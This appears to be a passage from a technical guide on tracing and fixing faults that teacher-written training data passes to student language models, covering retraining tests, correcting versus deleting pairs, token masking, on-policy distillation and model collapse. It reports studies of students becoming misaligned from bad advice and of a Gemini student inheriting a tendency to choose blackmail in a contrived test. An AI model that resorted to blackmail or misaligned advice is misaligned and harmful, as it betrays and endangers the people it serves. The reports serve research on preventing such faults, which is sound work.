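They recommend storing each item's source, prompt, temperature, and the versions of all models and code, along with its status before and after filtering. Each item also needs a fingerprint computed from its content, to detect later changes, and a link to the training runs that used it. Saving this information during generation takes little work.

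### Retraining without the suspects

To test whether the flagged pairs caused the fault, a developer removes or corrects them, trains the student again from the same base model, and measures the fault. A second student needs to train on data with the same number of randomly chosen pairs removed, because a smaller dataset can weaken a fault by itself. The effect of the flagged pairs is

$$r_{\text{random}} - r_{\text{flagged}},$$

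where $r$ is the fault rate after each kind of removal, averaged over several training runs.

*The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* trained 12 students per condition on bad career advice. Students trained on all of it gave misaligned answers about 45% of the time. Removing a random fifth of the training pairs hardly changed this rate. Removing the fifth with the highest influence scores lowered it to about 40%, while removing the fifth with the lowest scores raised it to almost 55%. The scores therefore helped identify the pairs that contributed to misalignment, but most of the misalignment remained after the highest-scoring fifth was removed. The rankings worked best on the model that had produced them, so a developer who changes the student should recalculate them.

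Murray and colleagues used retraining to confirm another fault in Tülu 3. The model had learned from about 250 pairs to reject questions with false premises, such as "When did James Watt invent the airplane?" It then also denied that Benjamin Franklin had invented the lightning rod. Students trained with fewer of these pairs, or with added questions about real inventions, made this mistake less often. All of them still rejected more than 90% of the false premises.

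A convincing list of suspect training pairs can fail the test. In *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, Rosser and Lee first tried several filtering methods on a mixture of 6,000 pairs of risky financial advice and 6,000 harmless pairs. Each method chose 6,000 pairs to remove.

| Pairs removed | Share that were risky advice | Misaligned answers after retraining |
|---|---|---|
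| None | – | 18.7% |
| Random | 50.3% | 13.9% |
| Chosen by influence estimate | 70.8% | 12.2% |
| Chosen by change in activations | 67.6% | 6.1% |
| Chosen by a classifier on activations | 76.4% | 2.7% |
| Chosen by a judge model | 97.3% | 0.0% |

The influence estimate found more of the risky pairs than the method based on changes in activations, but removing the pairs it chose helped much less. With 800 test answers per student, the influence estimate's advantage over random removal could be due to chance. The share of bad pairs a method finds therefore doesn't reliably predict how much removing its choices will help.

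Bouadi and colleagues (2026), in *From Behavior to Provenance*, found a similar mismatch in small models that make predictions from tables. They trained the models on 5,000 synthetic tasks with complete records of origin, some of which contained a misleading shortcut. TracIn ranked more of these shortcut tasks near the top than an influence function did. But when they removed only shortcut tasks, removing the ones the influence function ranked highest changed the model's accuracy more, relative to random removals, than removing TracIn's did. Comparing removals within one group shows whether a ranking adds information beyond the record of origin.

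Rosser and Lee then applied their methods to real fine-tuning data from OLMo 3. They looked at seven habits, including bold formatting, presenting both sides of an argument, telling users that their feelings are valid, and refusing harmful requests. Removing the 10% or 25% of examples most strongly linked to a habit was usually no better at reducing it than removing random ones, though refusal was a clear exception. Fewer than 0.2% of the examples combined the word "valid" with a word such as "feeling" or "concern", yet removing the 10% most strongly linked to that habit did not make such phrases less common in the student's output. Deleting the bold markers from the training data did not reduce bold text either.

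The best explanation is that the student already had most of these habits. Its base model had seen a lot of assistant-style text in earlier training, and fine-tuning on almost any conversation may bring out that style. Students trained only on programming problems still showed most of the habits, but did not learn to refuse. The experiment used a 1% sample of the data and trained only a small set of added parameters, so full training might give different results.

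A developer can check whether a habit was already in the base model before paying for a retraining run. Rosser and Lee took answers from the finished model, cut them off just before the habit appeared, and had the base model continue them. If the base model also shows the habit, removing fine-tuning pairs will probably not help.

Redundant pairs can also hide a real cause. If 400 pairs teach the same wrong formula and you remove only the 100 that a method flags, the student may still learn the formula from the other 300. Removing the whole group avoids this, which is another reason to search for similar pairs after finding the first few.

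Retraining usually takes the most compute. The published compute figures come from different datasets and hardware, so they allow only a rough comparison of the methods.

| Method | Reported cost | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Wording search | A few seconds per answer, once the data has an index | Liu |
| Ranking by fit | One fine-tuning run of a small model | Weber-Genzel and colleagues |
| Vector filter | 57 seconds per 1,000 pairs | Kowal and colleagues |
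| Projection difference | 142 seconds per 1,000 pairs | Kowal and colleagues |
| Influence function | 1,161 seconds per 1,000 pairs, plus the work of approximating the Hessian | Kowal and colleagues |
| Activations and gradients combined | 22 minutes for a seven-billion-parameter model, compared with 20 hours for an influence function | Li and colleagues |
| Matching differences in activations | About $30 for 378,000 preference examples | Goodfire |
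| Simplified gradient method | About $320 for the same examples | Goodfire |
| Judge model | About $500 for the same examples | Goodfire |

The $30 does not cover finding the 150 prompts, which was a large part of the work. To find them, the Goodfire researchers tested 8,000 prompts. For each one, they generated and graded 100 answers from each of two versions of the model, both with and without the formatting rule, for a total of 3.2 million answers.

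When the fault is a hidden trait of the teacher, there may be no small group of pairs to find, because the signal can be spread across all of the teacher's text. The useful comparison is then to replace everything that teacher wrote with another model's answers, which requires records of which pairs the teacher wrote.

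## Repairing the data and keeping errors out of the next model

Once a developer has found the pairs that caused a fault, the easiest repair is to delete them, but this often does little because the remaining data may not show what the student should do instead. The developer can instead correct the answers, replace them with another teacher's, exclude the faulty words from the loss, or have the teacher grade the student's own attempts.

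### Deleting pairs or correcting them

In *Correct, Don't Delete*, Epifano (2026) tested deletion and correction on the same training pairs. Half of the training data for Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct was bad medical advice (6,849 pairs), and half was ordinary conversation. Epifano picked some of the bad pairs at random and either deleted them or had a Gemini model rewrite each answer to be accurate and safe. The table shows the share of misaligned answers to 56 general questions, averaged over three training runs.

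| Bad pairs changed | Deleted | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.5% | 28.5% |
| 10% | 28.4% | 24.8% |
| 25% | 26.8% | 19.5% |
| 50% | 26.3% | 14.1% |

The gap at 10% could be chance, but the larger ones are unlikely to be. Correction also beat deletion with a Gemma model and with bad financial advice.

The error rate within one kind of instruction explains part of the difference between deleting bad pairs and correcting them. Deleting half of the bad medical pairs leaves nearly all the remaining medical advice bad, while correcting them makes half of the advice good. To test whether any correct medical advice would help as much, Epifano deleted a quarter of the bad pairs and added correct answers to the same number of new medical questions. This left 75% of the medical advice bad, as correcting a quarter of the pairs did. The student gave misaligned answers 23.1% of the time, compared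 with 26.8% after deletion alone and 19.5% after correction. Correcting the answers to the original questions may have an extra benefit, but the gap between correcting them and adding new pairs was clear in only one of two sets of three runs.

Rewording the bad advice without correcting it did not help. Correction also improved the student's medical answers, which scored 12.9 points out of 100 higher than after deletion when a quarter of the pairs were changed. On multiple-choice medical tests, every student scored within a point of the base model, so a developer who used only those tests could not tell whether a repair had worked.

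Corrections can also repair a student that has already learned the fault. After 107 further training steps on corrected answers, the rate of misaligned answers fell from 28.5% to 2.4%. Training on correct answers to other medical questions worked about as well (2.5%), while training on ordinary conversation lowered the rate only to 14.9%. The repaired students' medical answers still scored more than ten points below the base model's. Epifano did not test the students on prompts that resembled the bad data, where misaligned answers can persist after they have disappeared from ordinary questions.

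All these figures come from training a very small set of added parameters on data in which half the answers were deliberately harmful. A teacher's accidental mistakes are usually rarer, and correcting them might matter less.

The model that rewrites the answers can make mistakes too. A judge model found that 14 of the 1,712 corrected answers, or 0.8%, were still bad advice. When Epifano asked the rewriter only to reword answers, it turned "often considered harmless" into "completely safe". If one model rewrites every answer, a tendency like this can become a new systematic error. Rewriting can also break answers that depend on their exact form, so *Reclaiming Low-Quality Instruction Data with Rule-Guided LLM Reconstruction* (2025) leaves out code, tables and some mathematics. Rewritten pairs therefore need the same filters and hand checks as new ones.

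### Taking answers from another teacher

When a fault comes from the teacher's general character, there may be no particular mistake to correct. Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail* examines two such traits in Gemini 3 Flash, which sometimes doubted that the year was 2026 and sometimes chose blackmail in a contrived test. The researchers fine-tuned Flash's base model on answers to 10,000 instructions from the OLMo data. Both traits appeared when Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the answers, but not when QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1 did.

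The researchers then changed the teacher for only some of the instructions. When they replaced Gemini's answers to the 734 instructions where either teacher's answer mentioned a date, the student stopped doubting the year. When they replaced its answers to 540 instructions that led to role-play, the blackmail stopped. Dropping the same instructions had almost no effect. The researchers suspect that the student still learned the behaviour from milder forms of it in Gemini's other answers. These results are preliminary. The link between role-play and blackmail is the weaker of the two, because almost every change the researchers tried affected blackmail.

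A new teacher has its own faults, which students can learn from its answers. The students trained on answers from Kimi K2.5 and GLM 5.1 also tended to resemble their teachers on these two traits. A third trait, the student's tendency to express distress when repeatedly told it was wrong, hardly depended on the teacher, so changing teachers would not have fixed it. Before switching teachers, a developer should test the new one for the original fault and for others.

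### Dropping faulty tokens from the loss

Sometimes only a few words of an answer are wrong. A developer can leave the text as it is but give those tokens no weight in training:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\frac{\sum_t w_t \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})}{\sum_t w_t},$$

where $w_t$ is 0 for a dropped token and 1 for any other. In the Alpaca answer that correctly adds five numbers to 34 but gives their mean as 6.4, dropping "6.4" would keep the useful part. If later steps used 6.4, the developer would have to drop those too, or the student would learn to continue from the wrong number.

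In *TAME*, Masud and Parvez (2026) chose the tokens automatically, using the same bad medical advice as Epifano. They took a model that had become misaligned by training on this advice and measured how much the training had raised each token's probability. They then trained new, smaller students without the 40% of tokens whose probability had risen most.

| Student | All tokens | Random 40% dropped | Highest-scoring 40% dropped |
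|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 8.6% misaligned | 8.0% | 0.4% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 4.5% misaligned | 6.4% | 0.1% |

In the Llama data, many of the dropped tokens expressed unjustified certainty, such as "completely", "perfectly" and "safe". Few were medical terms. The student could still predict the medical words in the bad advice almost as well as a student trained with random tokens dropped, so it had probably learned much of the false medicine even though it no longer misbehaved in general. The study used one training run per condition. The highest-scoring tokens also tended to have low probability under the base model, so dropping them removed more of the training signal than dropping random tokens did.

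*Token Cleaning* (Pang, Di and colleagues, 2025) uses almost the same score for the opposite purpose. It compares a base model with a better one and keeps the tokens whose probability rises most from the first to the second. The score measures only what the second model has learned, including any errors. If that model has learned a wrong temperature formula, the method will keep the tokens that teach that formula.

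Pang and colleagues also prove, under simplified conditions, that the student's error is unlikely to exceed

$$\eta + \sqrt{\frac{2\log(4/\delta)}{M}},$$

where $M$ is the number of tokens, $\eta$ is the share that training wrongly keeps or drops, and $\delta$ is the chance that the bound fails. More data shrinks only the second term. The researchers know of no reliable way to estimate how many tokens deserve dropping, so they use a fixed share. A share that is too large removes good training material, and one that is too small leaves errors in.

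### Having the teacher grade the student's attempts

A student trained only on good answers may not learn to recover from its own mistakes. *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (2025) found that planting mistakes in multiplication training data, each followed by a correction, did not teach models to correct themselves. One example gives the sum of 9,872 and 86,380 as 106,252, then labels this a mistake and gives the right sum, 96,252. The training failed because the planted errors differed from the ones the models made on their own.

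On-policy distillation works with the student's own errors. The student writes an answer, and the teacher calculates how probable it finds each token. In the version that Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation* explains, the penalty for token $y_t$ is

$$\log \frac{p_S(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})}{p_T(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})},$$

where $p_S$ and $p_T$ are the student's and teacher's probabilities. If the student gives a token a probability of 0.5 and the teacher gives it 0.05, the penalty is log 10, or about 2.3, and training makes the token less likely. When the teacher's probability is the higher one, training makes the token more likely.

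On-policy distillation can be much more efficient than reinforcement learning. Thinking Machines cite results from the Qwen team, whose model scored 55.0 on AIME 2024 after ordinary distillation. On-policy distillation raised the score to 74.4 in 1,800 hours of processor time, while reinforcement learning raised it to 67.6 in 17,920 hours. The method is now common. Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026) reports that NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra learned from more than ten specialised teachers this way.

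On-policy distillation doesn't keep out the teacher's own errors. The students in the list experiment learned to stop early even when the faulty teacher only graded their outputs. The teacher also scores each token given what the student has already written, so it can miss a wrong answer that follows from an earlier mistake. Thinking Machines give the example of a question about ice cubes in a frying pan, where the answer is zero because the ice melts. The student treated the question as arithmetic, and the teacher penalised the phrases that led to the mistake but not the wrong final answer.

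A student's bad start can also mislead the teacher. In *O$^2$PD* (2026), a teacher working alone solved 85.8% of a set of mathematics problems, and its student solved 73.8%. The teacher's accuracy fell when it continued from the student's working, and fell further when it was given more of that working. *Outcome-Guided On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) found a marked decline on attempts that were going wrong. Its remedy is to grade correct attempts in full but only the early part of failed ones.

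Training only on hard problems can lower a student's accuracy, which matters most to a developer who wants to repair the student's weakest areas. In *Correcting or Continuing?*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) restricted training to problems the student solved in at most three quarters of its tries. Accuracy fell in all eight configurations they counted, although the student's probabilities moved closer to the teacher's. The same software raised a weaker student's score on school mathematics from 43.6% to 48.2%, so the software was not simply broken. The size of the harm is uncertain because the main test had only 30 problems, and three training runs of one configuration changed the score by −20.0, −6.7 and 0.0 points. The configurations also had much in common, so they are weaker evidence than eight independent experiments would be.

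The student can also learn a new fault that the teacher doesn't have. Yu, Yu and colleagues (2026) found in *Mismatch Matters* that the share of answers stuck in a repeating loop rose from 16.8% to 48.4% during on-policy distillation. One answer repeated "I hope it is correct" 149 times. Repetition makes a phrase more predictable to any language model, so the teacher soon gave each repetition a high probability. After 16 repetitions, the measured difference between teacher and student was 63 times smaller, so a developer watching that measure would have seen improvement. To fix this, the researchers train only on the tokens where the two models differ most and limit the largest penalties. With one weak student, this raised accuracy from about 7% to 20%.

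A teacher can penalise a student for correct text when the two models divide that text into tokens differently. *Revisiting On-Policy Distillation* (2026) describes a student that writes the marker for the start of its reasoning as three tokens where the teacher would use different ones.

Training a student on its own text may also narrow the range of its solutions. In *Learning What to Imitate* (2026), students fine-tuned on student-written solutions solved 11.1% of AIME 2024 problems per try, compared with 8.7% for students fine-tuned on teacher-written solutions. When given 64 tries per problem, the students trained on student-written solutions solved fewer problems (41.7% compared with 46.7%), though the difference could be chance because the test has only 30 problems.

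### How a fondness for goblins spread at OpenAI

A fault can start with a reward and reach a later model's training data before anyone notices. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (29 April 2026) describes how ChatGPT began to mention goblins, gremlins and other creatures in its metaphors. After users complained in November 2025 that the newly launched GPT-5.1 was too familiar, OpenAI checked the model's verbal habits. A safety researcher who had noticed the creatures asked for the check to include them. Use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the launch and "gremlin" by 52%, but OpenAI was not very concerned.

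The habit grew stronger with GPT-5.4 in March 2026, and a second investigation found it concentrated in responses written with the "Nerdy" personality. Users could choose this personality, whose instructions included undercutting pretension with playful language. It accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins. By these figures, goblins were mentioned nearly 80 times as often per response with this personality as without it.

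OpenAI then used Codex, its coding agent, to compare answers from reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same tasks that did not. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out because it tended to score answers with those words higher in 76.2% of the datasets examined. That reward applied only when the Nerdy instructions were present, but as mentions of the creatures rose under those instructions, they also rose by nearly the same proportion without them.

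OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March, removed the reward and filtered out training data that contained creature words, but GPT-5.5 had already started training. GPT-5.5 never had the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins and gremlins even more often than GPT-5.4. Its fine-tuning data contained many examples with these words. The investigation identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as part of the same habit, while most uses of "frog" were legitimate. As a stopgap, OpenAI told GPT-5.5 in Codex not to mention such creatures. According to Gizmodo's *‘The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us’*, this instruction appeared twice and allowed them only when "absolutely and unambiguously relevant".

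The measurements show that the reward favoured creature words, that the habit was concentrated in one personality, and that it grew outside that personality at the same time. The role of fine-tuning data is an inference. OpenAI describes a loop in which rewarded answers contain the habit, some of those answers become fine-tuning data, and the next model produces the habit more readily. The presence of creature words in GPT-5.5's data fits this account, but OpenAI does not report how many examples there were and did not train a comparison model without them. The same reward may also have influenced GPT-5.5 directly, because the model's training began before anyone had identified the cause.

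The post also gives no results for a model trained entirely after the changes. Mentions fell in GPT-5.4 when OpenAI retired the personality, but this removed the instructions that brought out the habit without retraining the model. The word filter deletes training data, and the Google DeepMind experiment suggests that a habit can persist after its clearest examples are removed.

### When each student becomes the next teacher

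If a developer uses each student to write the next student's training data, errors can build up over several rounds. A simple calculation illustrates this. Let $e_n$ be the error rate after round $n$, $s$ the share of errors that survive a round, and $g$ the rate of new errors. Then

$$e_{n+1} = s\,e_n + g,$$

and if $s$ is below 1, the rate settles at $g/(1-s)$. The table starts from a teacher with no errors and adds 4% in each round.

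| Round | $s = 0.6$ | $s = 0.9$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.0% | 4.0% |
| 2 | 6.4% | 7.6% |
| 5 | 9.2% | 16.4% |
| 10 | 9.9% | 26.1% |
| Eventually | 10% | 40% |

The two cases are identical after one round and still similar after two, so an early test is a poor guide to where the error rate will end up. In practice, $s$ and $g$ change over time, and $s$ is lower for random errors than for systematic ones, so the errors that remain after many rounds should be mostly systematic. If students make an error more often than their teachers, $s$ exceeds 1 and the rate keeps rising until nearly every answer is wrong.

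Model collapse is the decline of models trained repeatedly on generated data. Zverev, Koepke and Henriques (2025), in *On the Dangers of Bootstrapping Generation for Continual Learning and Beyond*, studied a worst case with image generators. They trained the first generator on real photographs of flowers and every later one only on generated images. The generated images moved further and further from the originals.

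Keeping real data in the training set helps reduce errors. In the illustration, if correct human-written pairs lowered $s$ from 0.9 to 0.45 and left $g$ unchanged, the error rate would settle at about 7% instead of 40%. *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning* (Luo, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reviews earlier studies in which errors stayed within a limit when generated data accumulated alongside the original real data. It also cites work which found that some collapse can persist unless the share of generated data shrinks towards zero. These findings are compatible, because an error rate can stay within a limit and still be higher than it would be with real data alone.

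Some of the most severe collapses may have had a simpler cause. In *Break Step*, Liu and Han (2026) trained StableLM-2-1.6B for three rounds on its own continuations of Wikipedia text. The share of distinct four-word sequences in its output fell from 0.98 to 0.15. When they gave one number in the script a different value each round, the share fell only to 0.95.

That number was the random seed, which determines the random draws a program makes. vLLM, the software they used, draws a random number for every possible token and picks the token whose probability is largest relative to its draw. When a batch of requests shares a seed, the draws favor the same tokens at the same position in every text. Training makes those tokens more likely, and if the next round reuses the seed, the same draws favor them again, so they are picked even more often. Giving each request its own seed prevented this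 in all seven models that had lost variety quickly.

Even with separate seeds, five of the eight models tested drifted gradually, and three became incoherent although their output stayed varied. The experiment used base models that continued text, not assistants that answered instructions. The fast loss did not occur at a temperature of 0.7, so it depends on the sampling settings.

Checking answers between rounds can prevent or reverse a decline, even when the checker is imperfect. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (2025) analyses this for a simple linear model. Filtering reduces random error but adds the checker's own bias, and the model improves in the short term when the reduction is larger than the added bias. Over many rounds, the bias is likely to matter more because the checker keeps passing the same kind of error. A checker that shares the teacher's misconceptions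 would leave $s$ near 1 for errors caused by those misconceptions, while lowering it for other errors.

A rising average can also hide a decline in particular skills. When Luo and colleagues had an outside model check the answers, even ordinary Self-Instruct data slightly raised a four-billion-parameter Qwen model's average on four tests, from 71.1 to 71.5. But they estimated that a Llama model trained on accumulated generated data had improved at math problems about money, where it was already strong, and got worse at algebra and scheduling, where it was weak. To remedy this, they generate new questions about the weak skills and select those on which the model gives several plausible but conflicting answers. This method raised the Qwen model's average to 72.9.
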